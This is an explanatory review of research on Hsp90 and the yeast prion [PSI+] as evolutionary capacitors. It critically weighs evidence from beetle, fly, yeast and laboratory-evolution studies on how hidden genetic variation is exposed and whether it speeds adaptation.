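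To look for a benefit of reduced eyes, the team compared siblings with normal and reduced eyes, so that the two groups had similar genetic backgrounds. Pairs spent a day before mating and three days of egg-laying in either constant light or a normal light-dark cycle, with too little flour to burrow into.

| Light | Mean offspring, normal eyes | Mean offspring, reduced eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cycle | 20.4 | 21.0 |
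| Constant light | 18.3 | 24.3 |

In constant light, the beetles with reduced eyes had a third more offspring, a statistically significant difference that did not appear in the normal light cycle. Smaller eyes may protect these light-avoiding beetles from stress, but the experiment did not test why they did better. It lasted only a few days, and beetles in a flour store can usually hide from light. The result shows that an exposed trait can be useful in a particular environment, but it is unknown how often wild beetles meet such an environment.

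### Was the beetle allele there beforehand?

Sayed and colleagues conclude that the stock already contained the allele for reduced eyes. Their best evidence is that the same locus was responsible after two different treatments, since independent new mutations would rarely occur at the same locus. The same 85 single-letter DNA differences also separated normal from reduced-eyed beetles in both lines, as expected if both had inherited the same old stretch of chromosome. However, the team sequenced only the treated lines and did not look for the allele in the original stock. They also did not find the variant itself. No change in the *atonal* protein matched the trait, so they suspect a change in nearby DNA that regulates the gene.

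It is also unclear how Hsp90 had hidden the allele. If a variant is visible only when Hsp90 is scarce, its effect should disappear when Hsp90 recovers, but these beetles had reduced eyes generations after the recovery. Alternatively, the allele may have been an ordinary rare recessive that the breeding scheme, not the treatment, exposed by bringing two copies together. This could explain why the trait appeared among grandchildren, if some of the paired beetles were siblings.

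It does not easily explain the first drug experiment, in which the trait appeared among the offspring, because both parents would have had to carry the allele. The team set up at most 13 pairs in any group. For an even chance that at least one of 13 pairs consisted of two carriers, about 23 percent of the stock would have to carry the allele. Roughly one untreated beetle in 60 would then have two copies and reduced eyes, and somebody would have noticed.

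Sayed and colleagues propose that the treatment also left epigenetic changes, which alter gene activity without changing the DNA sequence and can sometimes pass to offspring. They found that drugs affecting such changes restored normal eyes in up to a third of the offspring of reduced-eyed beetles. When both parents presumably carried one copy of the allele, 19.4 percent of their young had reduced eyes in the normal light cycle, significantly below the expected 25 percent, compared with 25.4 percent in constant light. An allele in the original stock together with a lasting epigenetic effect would fit all these results, but sequencing the untreated stock and inbreeding large numbers of untreated beetles would test more directly whether the allele was already there.

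### Whether impairing Hsp90 creates new mutations

Transposable elements are stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves to new places in the genome, where they may disrupt a gene. Animals use small RNA molecules to help suppress these elements in the cells that form eggs and sperm. In 2010 Specchia and colleagues found that this suppression works poorly in flies with too little Hsp90. They traced one abnormality, like those Rutherford and Lindquist had described, to a newly inserted element. If new insertions were the usual cause of such abnormalities, impairing Hsp90 would create new variation rather than expose existing variation.

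Siegal and Masel (2012), in *Hsp90 depletion goes wild*, reply that mobilizing transposable elements requires a greater impairment of Hsp90 than exposing hidden variation does. They draw on experiments with Piwi, a protein that works with Hsp90 to suppress transposable elements. In a sensitive strain of fly, mothers with one working copy of either the *piwi* or the Hsp90 gene have many more offspring with outgrowths on their eyes. Yet transposable elements are no more active than usual in mothers with one working copy of *piwi*. Halving Piwi therefore seems to be enough to expose hidden variation but not to mobilize the elements. Siegal and Masel infer that the same is true of Hsp90, whose activity Rutherford and Lindquist had roughly halved.

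Repeated results answer this objection better, because new insertions should produce different traits each time. The 2024 review by Tawfeeq and colleagues cites experiments in which inhibitors and mild heat consistently produced the same traits. The beetle crosses and the variants that Jarosz and Lindquist mapped in yeast also suggest that the genetic differences already existed. New mutations remain a serious possibility when Hsp90 is severely impaired. In yeast, for example, a large loss of Hsp90 makes cells gain or lose whole chromosomes, and some of the resulting cells grow better under stress.

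Even if the variants are old, selection needs time to act on them. Siegal and Masel argue that a capacitor can promote adaptation more than extra mutation would, but only if the release of variation lasts for several generations and stops once the useful trait no longer depends on it. They knew of no evidence on how long a natural shortage of Hsp90 exposes variation. Peuß, Eggert and colleagues (2015), in *Downregulation of the evolutionary capacitor Hsp90 is mediated by social cues*, found one natural trigger. Healthy flour beetles reduced the activity of an Hsp90 gene when kept with wounded ones for 12 or 18 hours, perhaps because wounded neighbours are a sign of danger. They did not test whether this exposed hidden traits.

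### Whether the exposed traits are mostly harmful

Many of the flies in the 1998 experiment were badly deformed, and critics argued that natural selection would remove them in any environment. Lindquist herself said in a press release carried by Newswise that most of the traits in earlier studies would have been detrimental.

Carey, Gorman and Rutherford (2006), in *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change*, tested the critics' claim on the lines selected for and against deformed eyes. Although the deformity was up to 120 times as common in some lines as in others, the two sets of lines did not differ consistently in hatching, survival to adulthood, egg production or lifespan. Both sets also did equally poorly in crowded vials with ordinary flies, in an experiment that produced about 35,000 counted offspring. In a further 1,432 families with different mixtures of the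 relevant genes, higher rates of deformity were not associated with lower survival or fertility.

The tests could have missed some of the harm, because every fly in the selected lines also carried a mutation that impairs vision, and a deformed eye does little further harm to an animal that already sees badly. The lines had also been bred for more than 40 generations, during which selection could replace the more harmful alleles with less harmful ones that had the same effect on the eye. Carey and colleagues regard this replacement as an advantage of having many hidden variants. But because of it, the results are weak evidence about the fitness of the first flies to show the trait, which would matter most in nature. Carey and colleagues could not think of an environment in which the deformity would help.

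A natural variant of the Hsp90 gene provides evidence that the mutations Hsp90 buffers can be harmful. In *Hsp90 is important for fecundity, longevity, and buffering of cryptic deleterious variation* (2012), Chen and Andreas Wagner studied wild flies with a transposable element inserted beside the gene, which halved its activity. When inbred, flies with the variant lost fitness faster than flies without it, and mild heat drove populations with the variant to extinction. Inbreeding brings together harmful recessive alleles, and low Hsp90 apparently made their effects worse.

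Some exposed traits are therefore useful, such as those that improved growth in yeast and the small eyes that helped beetles in constant light. But a few examples do not show what share of hidden variants is useful. Yeast provides the best evidence on that question because biologists can test many strains in many conditions, though growth rate is a much simpler trait than the shape of an eye or a wing.

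### New mutations and variants that selection has sorted

Hsp90 can also strengthen the effects of mutations, which biologists call potentiation. Cowen and Lindquist found an example in *Candida albicans*, a yeast that infects people. When they lowered Hsp90 activity, fewer mutants resistant to the antifungal drug fluconazole appeared. Hsp90 supports a regulatory protein that the yeast needs to withstand the drug, and without this protein the resistance mutations had little effect. In nematodes, by contrast, Hsp90 can buffer a mutation. Worms with a certain defective gene often develop abnormally, but those that happen to make more Hsp90 do so far less often.

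To find out whether Hsp90 more often buffers new mutations or potentiates them, researchers need mutations that selection has not already filtered, for the reason Hermisson and Wagner gave. *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map* applies their argument to Hsp90. Suppose that of 100 new mutations, 50 are buffered, with effects only when Hsp90 is impaired, and 50 are potentiated, with effects only when it works. In normal conditions selection can act only on the potentiated mutations. If it removes 90 percent of them, 50 buffered variants and 5 potentiated ones remain. An experimenter who then impairs Hsp90 will see ten variants' effects appear for every one that disappears, even though Hsp90 is equally likely to buffer or potentiate a new mutation.

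Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues tested this with 94 lines of baker's yeast descended from one ancestor. Earlier researchers had restarted every line 100 times from a single randomly chosen colony, over about 2,000 generations, so that most mutations survived whether or not they were harmful. Each line had accumulated about four single-letter mutations and other small changes. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues grew the lines with and without a low dose of geldanamycin, which inhibits Hsp90. They photographed hundreds of cells of each and summarized 132 aspects of cell shape in 29 measures.

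As in the test of the yeast gene HTZ1, if Hsp90 buffered mutations, the lines should have differed more when it was impaired. Instead, they differed significantly less in 7 of the 29 measures and significantly more in none. The team repeated the experiment on four collections of yeasts that had lived under natural or brewing conditions, and in all four, inhibiting Hsp90 tended to make the strains more different. A third test used 78 offspring of a cross between two distant strains. Selection had acted on each parent's alleles but never on the new combinations, and inhibition again tended to reduce the differences.

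The opposite results are expected under the filtering argument, and the cross makes it unlikely that the ancestor of the 94 lines was just unusual. A second Hsp90 inhibitor with an unrelated structure changed the lines in almost the same way, so the results probably do not come from a side effect of geldanamycin.

In all the collections, however, most of the interaction between Hsp90 and the strains' genes changed the strains' rank order rather than buffering or potentiating variation. For example, a strain with an unusually large bud angle might end up with an unusually small one while another moved the opposite way, leaving the overall spread about the same. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues therefore prefer to call the interaction epistasis.

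This is the best available evidence on whether Hsp90 canalizes development, and it counts against the idea, in agreement with the HTZ1 result. But it concerns the shape of single cells under mild inhibition, and an animal's development depends far more than cell shape does on the signalling proteins that Hsp90 supports. There appears to be no comparable study of unselected mutations in flies or fish. An Hsp90 shortage still exposes hidden variation in natural populations, so the result is not evidence against the existence of that variation.

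### Gim3 and other chaperones

Siegal and Masel asked whether Hsp90 would stand out if biologists impaired every other gene in the same way. Some other proteins have similar effects. In thale cress, damage to the gene *AGO1* exposes hidden variation in flowering time and leaf development, at different loci from those that Hsp90 buffers. The bacterial chaperone GroEL is a better candidate for a true buffer, because researchers have tested it with mutations that had built up under little selection. Producing extra GroEL improved the growth of bacteria burdened with such mutations but did not improve the growth of their ancestors, according to a 2024 review by Tawfeeq and colleagues.

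Tawfeeq, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2026), in *Gim3 buffers and potentiates de novo mutations that affect fluconazole susceptibility*, studied Gim3, a yeast protein that helps fold parts of the cell's internal skeleton. It had been one of the strongest buffers of new mutations in the group's earlier screen of about 4,500 genes. The team put the Gim3 gene on a small ring of DNA that they could make the cells discard. They used a chemical to cause roughly 100 mutations per genome and spread the cells on a high dose of fluconazole. Cells with Gim3 formed 4.2 times as many colonies as cells without it. Removing the gene from 217 of the surviving mutants made 182 of them (84 percent) grow less well on the drug.

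In these experiments Gim3 mostly potentiated new mutations, perhaps partly by stabilizing altered proteins. Of 44 mutants that depended on Gim3, 23 had mutations in the gene for Erg3, an enzyme that makes a toxic product when fluconazole is present. Two of the altered enzymes broke down faster without Gim3, but normal Erg3 did not. Stabilization can't be the whole explanation, because yeast with no Erg3 grows well on the drug, so breaking down the altered enzyme faster should help the yeast grow.

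The sampling also biases the 84 percent figure, this time in favour of potentiation. The team had chosen mutants that grew on fluconazole when Gim3 was present, so a mutation that helps only when Gim3 is absent could not have entered the sample.

A second experiment had more mixed results. Tawfeeq and colleagues let 76 yeast populations adapt to a moderate dose of fluconazole for about 35 generations, isolated one clone from each and deleted its Gim3 gene. On a high dose of the drug, 33 clones grew less well after the deletion, 15 grew better and 28 did not change. Without the drug, 23 grew less well and 35 grew better. Like Hsp90, Gim3 interacts with many mutations, but whether it helps or hinders the cells that carry them depends on the mutation and the environment.

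## The yeast prion [PSI+] and whether evolvability can be selected

A natural shortage of Hsp90 may be too brief for selection to act on the variants it exposes. Baker's yeast (*Saccharomyces cerevisiae*) has a capacitor whose effects can last for many generations, because cells pass its altered state to their descendants. It is a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other copies of the protein misfold. Geneticists call it [PSI+] and cells without it [psi−].

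Discussions of [PSI+] often conflate three claims: that the prion reveals hidden variation, that this variation sometimes helps the yeast, and that yeast evolved the ability to form the prion because the variation helps. Laboratory experiments leave little doubt that the prion reveals variation. Biologists still dispute how often the variation helps, and the claim that the ability evolved for that reason rests mostly on mathematical models.

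### How the switch works

A ribosome makes a protein by moving along a messenger RNA and adding one amino acid for each codon, a group of three letters. Three of the 64 codons are stop signals. When the ribosome reaches one of them, a protein called Sup35 helps release the finished chain.

The prion domain of Sup35 can fold into flat sheets that stack into a fibre. Wickner, Hayashi and Edskes (2025) explain in *Anti-Prion Systems in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* that the fibre copies its shape because each amino acid lines up with, and attracts, the same amino acid in the neighbouring molecule. A new Sup35 molecule that joins the end of the fibre therefore settles into the same fold.

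Sup35 in fibres does little to help ribosomes stop, so ribosomes in [PSI+] cells more often read past a stop codon and keep adding amino acids until the next one. Griswold and Masel (2009), in *Complex Adaptations Can Drive the Evolution of the Capacitor [PSI+]*, put the chance of this at 0.3 percent in normal cells and 1 percent in [PSI+] cells. True and Lindquist (2000), in *A yeast prion provides a mechanism for genetic variation and phenotypic diversity*, measured 0.2 to 16 percent in [PSI+] cells, depending on the strain and the stop codon.

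The extra sequence comes from two sources. One is the DNA just after a gene's normal stop codon, which varies a good deal between strains because it is seldom translated into protein. Two strains that make the same protein in the [psi−] state may therefore make versions with different tails in the [PSI+] state. The other source is a gene interrupted by a premature stop codon. Reading past that codon restores a little of the full-length protein, which shows the effects of any other mutations the gene accumulated while out of use.

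When a yeast cell buds, pieces of fibre pass into the daughter cell and convert the Sup35 it makes. The chaperone Hsp104 produces these pieces by breaking up longer fibres, so experimenters can cure yeast of the prion by blocking Hsp104 with guanidine hydrochloride, without changing the yeast's DNA. Cells also switch spontaneously. True and Lindquist give a rate of one in 100,000 to one in 10 million for the change from [psi−] to [PSI+], and the reverse is also rare.

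### Evidence that the prion reveals variation

True and Lindquist compared [PSI+] and [psi−] cells of seven laboratory strains in more than 150 growth tests with different foods, salts, metals, poisons and temperatures. They made the [psi−] cells by removing the prion from [PSI+] cells of the same strain, so the two kinds of cell in each strain had the same genes.

On standard rich medium, the [PSI+] and [psi−] cells of each strain grew about equally well. In nearly half of the conditions, however, the prion substantially changed the growth of at least some strains, and each strain had its own pattern of changes. Making the medium slightly more acidic (pH 6.0 instead of 6.8) favoured the [psi−] cells of one strain and the [PSI+] cells of another. Lithium slowed the [PSI+] cells of one strain but helped those of two others. If the prion simply made cells sick or hardy, it should have affected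 all seven strains alike. It clearly did so in only one condition, a high dose of zinc, which slowed the [PSI+] cells of every strain.

The strains are not all independent, because six of them belong to two families of three. They also differed in how strongly the prion impaired Sup35, which could explain some of the differences between them without hidden sequences.

In 2004 True, Berlin and Lindquist tested three possible explanations for the varied traits and found that reading past stop codons contributed to every trait they examined. The traits depended on several genes, and when the team reshuffled those genes through sexual reproduction, the resulting yeast often kept a trait after losing the prion. This is a form of genetic assimilation. It probably happened because some offspring inherited enough alleles favouring the trait to show it at normal levels of read-through, as in the threshold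 model of Waddington's flies. True told MIT News that her team had not previously seen a prion benefit a cell in a way that could affect evolution.

Fitzpatrick, O'Brien and colleagues (2011), in *Assessment of Inactivating Stop Codon Mutations in Forty Saccharomyces cerevisiae Strains*, traced one trait to a stop codon. They sequenced two [PSI+] laboratory strains and found 22 genes with premature stop codons in one and four in the other. The second strain resisted some chemicals that damage the cell wall, but only while it carried the prion. One of its four interrupted genes, YBR074W, probably encodes an enzyme that cuts proteins. An intact copy of this gene partly restored resistance in cells cured of the prion, but a shortened copy did not. The researchers also looked for proteins that had permanently gained longer tails in the two [PSI+] strains and found none, although such proteins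 might be expected if the prion had helped the strains adapt.

The prion has little effect on yeast growing under standard conditions. Chan, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *The [PSI+] yeast prion does not wildly affect proteome composition*, measured 3,640 soluble proteins in such yeast. Only 36 differed at least twofold between [PSI+] and [psi−] cells, and only two protein fragments might have come from beyond a normal stop codon. This agrees with True and Lindquist's finding that the two kinds of cells grew equally well on rich medium. It also means that most of the hidden sequence has little effect even when the prion exposes it, at least under favorable conditions.

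Chan and colleagues also found that three of the eight [PSI+] strains they analysed had an extra chromosome. In two of these it was chromosome I, which carries the damaged gene that researchers had used to pick out [PSI+] cells. An extra copy of the gene presumably makes a cell more likely to be picked. A trait that seems to come from the prion may therefore come from the extra chromosome. Curing a [PSI+] strain of the prion to make its prion-free partner, as True and Lindquist did, reduces this risk because both strains start with the same chromosomes.

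### How often the revealed traits help

In True and Lindquist's tests, the prion improved growth in more than a quarter of the cases where it had any effect. Later papers often repeat this figure as a sign of the prion's value. It is surprisingly high for a random disruption of protein synthesis, but a cell that switches to [PSI+] in an arbitrary new environment is still more likely to be harmed than helped. The tests also used laboratory strains, whose premature stop codons may have built up under relaxed laboratory conditions.

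Wild yeast provides a better test. Halfmann, Jarosz and colleagues (2012), in *Prions are a common mechanism for phenotypic inheritance in wild yeasts*, examined about 700 wild strains. According to the review *Prion-like domains as epigenetic regulators, scaffolds for subcellular organization*, 10 of 690 strains carried [PSI+], 43 carried a prion of the protein Rnq1 and 6 a prion of Mot3. Halfmann and colleagues found that the [PSI+] and Mot3 prions often improved growth under stressful conditions. In one strain, sexual reproduction soon made such a trait independent of the prion. In a further genetic screen, they found signs of unidentified prions in a third of the wild strains.

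An earlier survey had found no [PSI+] in 70 wild strains, and some biologists concluded that the prion was a laboratory artefact. The two surveys are compatible, because if 10 in 690 strains carry the prion, a sample of 70 has a 36 percent chance of containing none.

The accounts of [PSI+]'s benefits are harder to reconcile. Wickner and colleagues write that other laboratories could not reproduce the benefits described in 2000 and 2012. The review of prion-like domains reports only that one study failed to replicate several of the advantages in wild strains, and still concludes that most of the evidence favours a useful role.

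Some failed replications may reflect differences in the yeast. Son (2025), in *Detection system- and strain-dependent diversity of de novo [PSI+] prion generation*, isolated [PSI+] cells with two different marker genes, each containing a stop codon that the cell must read past to grow. In one common laboratory strain, none of the [PSI+] cells isolated with the first marker could grow when tested with the second. Sup35 can form fibres with several folds, called prion variants, and laboratories that select cells in different ways may study different variants. A failed replication is therefore weaker evidence against the original report. But if a benefit appears only with a particular strain, variant and medium, it is probably uncommon in nature.

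Some benefits of [PSI+] may not come from hidden variation. Wang, Melki and Kabani (2017), in *A prolonged chronological lifespan is an unexpected benefit of the [PSI+] prion*, found that the prion hardly affected growth but made yeast cells live longer once they had stopped dividing. Wild yeast spends much of its time in this non-dividing state. However, Wickner and colleagues cite work showing that [PSI+] cells are slow to start growing again afterwards.

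### The case that [PSI+] is a disease

Wickner and colleagues regard [PSI+] as a disease of yeast. They point out that most of its variants are very toxic or lethal, which makes sense because a cell cannot live without some working Sup35. Experiments on growth have to use the milder variants.

Wickner and colleagues also take the rarity of [PSI+] in wild yeast as evidence that it is harmful. The offspring of a [PSI+] and a [psi−] cell normally inherit the prion, so it spreads through mating much as an infection does and should become common unless it harms its host. The 2-micron plasmid, a small ring of DNA, also spreads this way and slows growth by 2 to 3 percent, yet the review *Yeast Prions* reports that 38 of 70 wild strains carried it. Because [PSI+] is rarer, Wickner and colleagues infer that even its mildest forms must do more harm than the plasmid.

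This inference depends on how often unrelated yeast cells mate. According to *Yeast Prions*, the biologists who drew the inference put the rate at about 1 percent of cell divisions, in which case a prion that reduced fitness by much less than 1 percent would spread. Griswold and Masel used genetic data from *Saccharomyces paradoxus*, a close wild relative of baker's yeast. The data suggest that about one offspring in 1,000 comes from sex and that only 1 percent of those come from random mating, or one in 100,000 overall.

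At that rate, infection hardly matters, and the prion's frequency depends on how often new prions form and how strongly selection acts against them. If one cell in 100,000 forms the prion each generation and 1 percent of cells carry it, it reduces fitness by an average of about 0.00001/0.01, or 0.1 percent. The two camps agree that [PSI+] is harmful on average, but their estimates of the harm differ more than tenfold, largely because they assume such different mating habits.

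Defenders of the switch point out that Sup35 has kept its ability to form a prion for more than 800 million years of fungal evolution, which suggests that something maintains it. Wickner and colleagues reply that the prion domain has another function, which is to help Sup35 gather into droplets when a cell is under stress. True and Lindquist had already found evidence that the domain does something even when no prion is present. In the two strains they tested, cells without the domain coped better with the poison benomyl than either [PSI+] or [psi−] cells did.

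An experiment with scrambled proteins supports this explanation. Researchers made five versions of the prion domain with its amino acids in random order, and all five could still form a prion. The ability therefore depends on which amino acids the domain contains and hardly at all on their order. If selection preserves that mixture for some other reason, it also preserves the ability to form a prion.

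Yeast also has several systems that suppress the prion. Three of them together make it appear about 5,000 times less often. Wickner and colleagues looked for such systems because they expected cells to have evolved defences against a disease. But the proteins involved have other functions, such as folding new proteins and destroying faulty messenger RNA, so they may suppress prions only incidentally. Strong suppression is also compatible with the prion being a useful switch, because a switch that usually does harm should operate rarely.

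### More switching under stress

If switching to [PSI+] evolved because it produces new traits, it should happen more often when a cell's existing traits suit its conditions poorly. Tyedmers, Madariaga and Lindquist (2008), in *Prion Switching in Response to Environmental Stress*, tested this by exposing [psi−] yeast to salt, heat and various poisons for 12 to 24 hours and then counting the cells that had become [PSI+]. Stress increased switching up to 60-fold, and more severe stress generally had a larger effect.

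| Salt (NaCl) concentration | Number of cells relative to control | Frequency of new [PSI+] cells relative to control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 M | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 M | about half | 4 times |
| 2 M | about a tenth | about 10 times |

Cells kept in plain water or without sugar stopped multiplying but did not switch more often, so slow growth alone was not the cause. Brief shocks had no significant effect.

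Tyedmers and colleagues used a strain whose altered Sup35 makes it switch unusually easily, because normal switching is too rare to measure conveniently. Even if ordinary yeast responded in the same proportion, a sixtyfold increase would raise a rate of one in a million only to about one in 17,000, so nearly all cells would keep their old traits.

The team also grew mixtures of [PSI+] and [psi−] cells under each stress. The prion gave a clear advantage in two conditions and was neutral or harmful in the others. Stress therefore promotes switching whether or not switching helps. A mechanism for producing new traits when a cell is doing badly would have this effect, but so would stress that makes proteins, including Sup35, misfold. Tyedmers and colleagues attribute the response to disturbed protein folding and suggest that the prion domain first arose by accident. The result removes an objection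 to the idea of an evolved switch but provides little evidence for it.

### Whether selection can favour a future benefit

Evolvability is a population's capacity to produce heritable variation that selection can use. The most ambitious claim about [PSI+] is that yeast has kept the ability to form it because the prion increases evolvability. The obvious objection is that carriers of an allele that permits the prion leave slightly fewer descendants in almost every generation, and selection cannot favor the allele for a benefit that may arrive 100,000 generations later. *Prion-driven evolution* (Wells, 2000) summarizes an early response by the biologists Partridge and Barton, who accepted True and Lindquist's data but proposed that the variability was a side effect of disrupted gene expression.

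Masel answers that the switch is a form of bet-hedging, which biologists accept in other organisms. Many annual plants produce some seeds that stay dormant through the next growing season. Suppose a seed that germinates leaves ten seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. A lineage whose seeds all germinate multiplies tenfold every good year but dies out in the first bad one. A lineage that keeps 20 percent of its seeds dormant multiplies 8.2-fold in a good year and survives a bad one with a fifth of its seeds. Dormancy can evolve without foresight because the plants alive today descend from those that had dormant seeds in past bad years.

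Hedging slows a yeast lineage's growth very little. If one cell in 100,000 switches to [PSI+] per generation, the lineage loses only about 0.001 percent of its growth even if every switched cell dies. The toxicity of most prion variants therefore adds little to the loss, although it reduces the number of switched cells that could prove useful.

Even a fitness loss of 0.00001 per generation reduces the ratio of switching to non-switching yeast to less than 1 percent of its starting value over 500,000 generations. The allele must therefore become useful before selection eliminates it. In 2003 Masel and Aviv Bergman modelled this process and concluded that the ability to form [PSI+] was more likely to have spread because of its effect on evolvability than by chance, provided that reading past stop codons became useful at least once in a million years.

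Dormant seeds are an imperfect analogy, because a dormant seed reliably survives a bad year, while a yeast cell that switches benefits only if its genome happens to contain hidden sequences that suit an environment it has never met. Such sequences should be somewhat better than random ones, since normal cells express them slightly and selection can remove the worst. But the argument that selection favors switching depends on how often it helps in the wild, which nobody knows.

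### When an adaptation needs two changes

Ordinary mutation can also expose the sequence beyond a stop codon. A mutation that destroys the stop codon does this permanently and at full strength, and it leaves all the other stop codons alone. If one such mutation is enough, the prion provides little advantage.

The comparison changes if the yeast needs two specific mutations and neither helps without the other. Suppose a population has a billion cells, one cell in 10 million switches to [PSI+] per generation, and each mutation occurs in one cell in a billion.

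| Route to the new trait | How often or how soon it occurs |
|---|---|
| Switch to [PSI+] | about 100 cells in every generation |
| One specific mutation, if one is enough | about one cell in every generation |
| Both mutations in the same cell in the same generation | once in a billion generations |
| One mutation after the other, if each is harmless alone | first case after about 30,000 generations |
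| One mutation after the other, if each alone reduces fitness by 1 percent | once in about 5 million generations |

The last two rows are usually a fairer comparison than the billion generations that advocates of the prion can cite, because cells with one of the mutations build up in the population and can later acquire the other. The prion is still far quicker, but only if both useful sequences are already present beyond their stop codons and small amounts of the extended proteins are enough to help. The prion also exposes thousands of other sequences at the same time, some of which may be harmful.

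[PSI+] can be a temporary solution that keeps a lineage growing until mutations remove the two stop codons. Cells that then lose the prion keep the new trait and regain accurate protein synthesis. Masel contrasts this with mutator alleles, which raise the mutation rate and leave lasting damage elsewhere in the genome.

### What sex does to the switch

Sexual recombination soon separates a mutator allele from any useful mutation it causes, so the allele gains little from that mutation. Sex creates a slightly different problem for [PSI+]. Yeast that never forms the prion itself can acquire it by mating with yeast that does. It then benefits when the prion is useful and avoids the harm of useless switching the rest of the time. Griswold and Masel call the alleles of such yeast "cheaters".

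They simulated a population with an effective size of 5 million in which one allele allowed cells to form the prion, at a rate of one in 100,000 per generation, and another prevented it. The environment occasionally changed to one in which the prion was useful and later changed back. In some simulations a single extended protein was enough for adaptation, while in others two different ones had to work together.

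| Extended proteins needed | Offspring produced by sex | Did selection favour the switch? |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% (the estimate for wild yeast) | No |
| Two | 0.1% | Yes |
| Two | 1% | Yes |
| Two | 10% | Only if the benefit was large |

The size of the population explains the first row. With 10 million copies of a gene and a 1.3 in a billion chance in each generation that any copy loses its stop codon, a new mutant appears about every 80 generations, so the population soon adapts without the prion. When two changes were necessary, the population usually adapted through the prion before it could adapt by mutation, and the allele that allowed the prion to form spread as a result. Cheaters did not stop this, because unrelated yeast mate so seldom that the cheaters acquired the prion too late.

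The switch also needed an opportunity at least about once every 500,000 generations, and each new environment had to last long enough for the adapted yeast to take over. These conditions seem easy to meet for a microbe that can divide several times a day. The argument is harder to make for animals, since Griswold and Masel doubt that a similar switch could evolve in a species that always reproduces sexually. Even if [PSI+] evolved for evolvability, that would therefore be a poor reason to think that Hsp90 did.

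The model assumes that environments exist in which [PSI+] helps by exposing exactly the right pair of proteins, and it treats the prion as one mild state, without the lethal variants that Wickner and colleagues describe. It shows that selection could have favoured the switch in yeast, but not that the necessary opportunities arose. To show that, researchers would need to find natural adaptations that required the loss of two or more stop codons, and then show that the prion came before the mutations.

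The switch's survival also has a simpler explanation. At the lowest rate that True and Lindquist give, one cell in 10 million, switching reduces fitness by about 0.0000001 per generation. In a population with an Ne of 5 million, drift begins to outweigh selection at roughly this level. If cells need the prion domain for another purpose, the domain could therefore keep its rare tendency to misfold for a very long time, whether or not the misfolding ever helped.

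## Evolution in the laboratory: does hidden variation speed adaptation?

Biologists can only infer how hidden variation affected wild yeast in the past, but in the laboratory they can build it up deliberately and observe its effects. The experiment begins with an accumulation phase, in which researchers repeatedly mutate a gene and discard variants that no longer perform their usual function, so the remaining variants differ in sequence but still work. In the challenge phase, they select for a new function and compare the population's progress with that of a control population that skipped the accumulation phase. Heat shocks and Hsp90 inhibitors can show that a population holds hidden variation, but this design also tests whether that variation makes the population adapt faster.

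### An RNA enzyme with a new substrate

Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011), in *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme*, used a ribozyme from the bacterium *Azoarcus* that cuts a short strand of RNA and joins part of the strand to its own end. Only ribozymes carrying this extra piece could be copied for the next generation. The team expected the ribozyme to tolerate many mutations because it still works at 80°C.

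Two lines, A and B, accumulated about one mutation per molecule per generation for ten generations. Line B also had to function in formamide, which destabilizes RNA about as much as warming it by 13.5°C. At the end, both lines were as active as at the start, although fewer than 1 percent of the molecules still had the original sequence.

The team then replaced the usual strand with one that has a sulfur atom instead of an oxygen at the bond the ribozyme cuts. The original ribozyme cuts this bond, but less efficiently. Lines A and B and a control from the original population each started with about 10 trillion molecules, and the mutation rate fell to about one mutation per six molecules per generation. By generation 5, activity had risen by an average of 19.5 percent per generation in line A, 15.5 percent in line B and 2.5 percent in the control. Line A had adapted about eight times as fast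 as the control, and line B about six times as fast.

These ratios are rough, because Hayden and colleagues calculated them for the generation with the widest gap and ran only one population per condition. The control also had a little variation, because its molecules had been through one round of mutation, but this should have narrowed the gap.

### What the successful ribozymes had in common

The sequences are better evidence than the ratios. A combination of four mutations, which the team named Azo*, spread in both lines. By generation 8 it made up 23 percent of line B and 8 percent of line A, but only 0.2 percent of the control. Azo* reacts with the new substrate more than twice as fast as the original ribozyme.

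Azo* did not appear in the samples from the accumulation phase, but molecules carrying some of its four mutations did. By the end of the phase, about 10 percent of the lines' molecules carried at least one of the mutations, and many in line B carried two or three. In the first generation of the control, a fraction of a percent of the sampled molecules had two and none had three. On the old substrate, three of the mutations had no significant effect on their own, but the fourth reduced activity by a third, so not all of this variation was fully hidden.

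A rough calculation shows the value of the head start. In the challenge phase, a molecule had about one chance in 3,000 per generation of gaining any particular mutation. About 60 million molecules passed through the narrowest step of each copying cycle. If 1 percent of them already had three of the four mutations, about 200 would gain the fourth in every generation. A molecule with only one would need three more, and the chance of gaining all three at once is about one in 27 billion. The control could still gain them one at a time, and a pair of mutations at two of the four positions was spreading in it. It seems to have been at an earlier stage of the same evolutionary path as the other lines.

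The most common new genotype in line A, AzoΔ, lacks seven bases and has seven other mutations. It made up 31 percent of the line by generation 8, even though it cannot react with the new substrate on its own. It works only when mixed with an active ribozyme, such as Azo* or the original, so its success depended on having them nearby. AzoΔ and Azo* each combine several mutations, which a population starting from a single sequence would take a long time to assemble.

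### Yellow proteins that turn green

In 2019 Jia Zheng, Joshua Payne and Andreas Wagner applied the design to a protein in living cells. They put the gene for a yellow fluorescent protein into the bacterium *E. coli*, let it accumulate mutations while the protein stayed yellow, and then selected for green. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) reports that populations with accumulated variation evolved the new colour faster and reached higher fitness than populations without it. The populations with accumulated variation also ended with more varied sets of mutations, while those without it tended to converge on the same few.

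Zheng, Payne and Wagner concluded that the accumulated mutations had loosened constraints on the order in which useful mutations could arise. For example, mutation X might make the protein greener but stop it from folding unless mutation Y, which does nothing by itself, is also present. Selection would remove X from a control population that lacks Y, but X would be useful at once in proteins that already carry Y. Which mutations have accumulated is partly a matter of chance, so populations under identical selection can take different routes. Hidden variation then speeds up adaptation but makes its outcome harder to predict.

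### When more variation meant slower adaptation

A follow-up shows that the quality of variation matters more than its amount. In *Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability*, Zheng, Guo and Wagner (2020) again evolved yellow proteins towards green, but varied how strictly they selected for yellow beforehand. They ran four replicate populations under each of three regimes for four generations, with an average of 0.84 new amino-acid changes per protein per generation. They then selected all 12 populations for green in the same way for another four generations.

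| Selection for yellow in the first phase | Cells kept | Yellow fluorescence after the first phase | Genetic diversity | Evolution of green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | brightest 20% | nearly doubled | lowest | fastest |
| Weak | all that glowed above background | reduced but steady | intermediate | intermediate |
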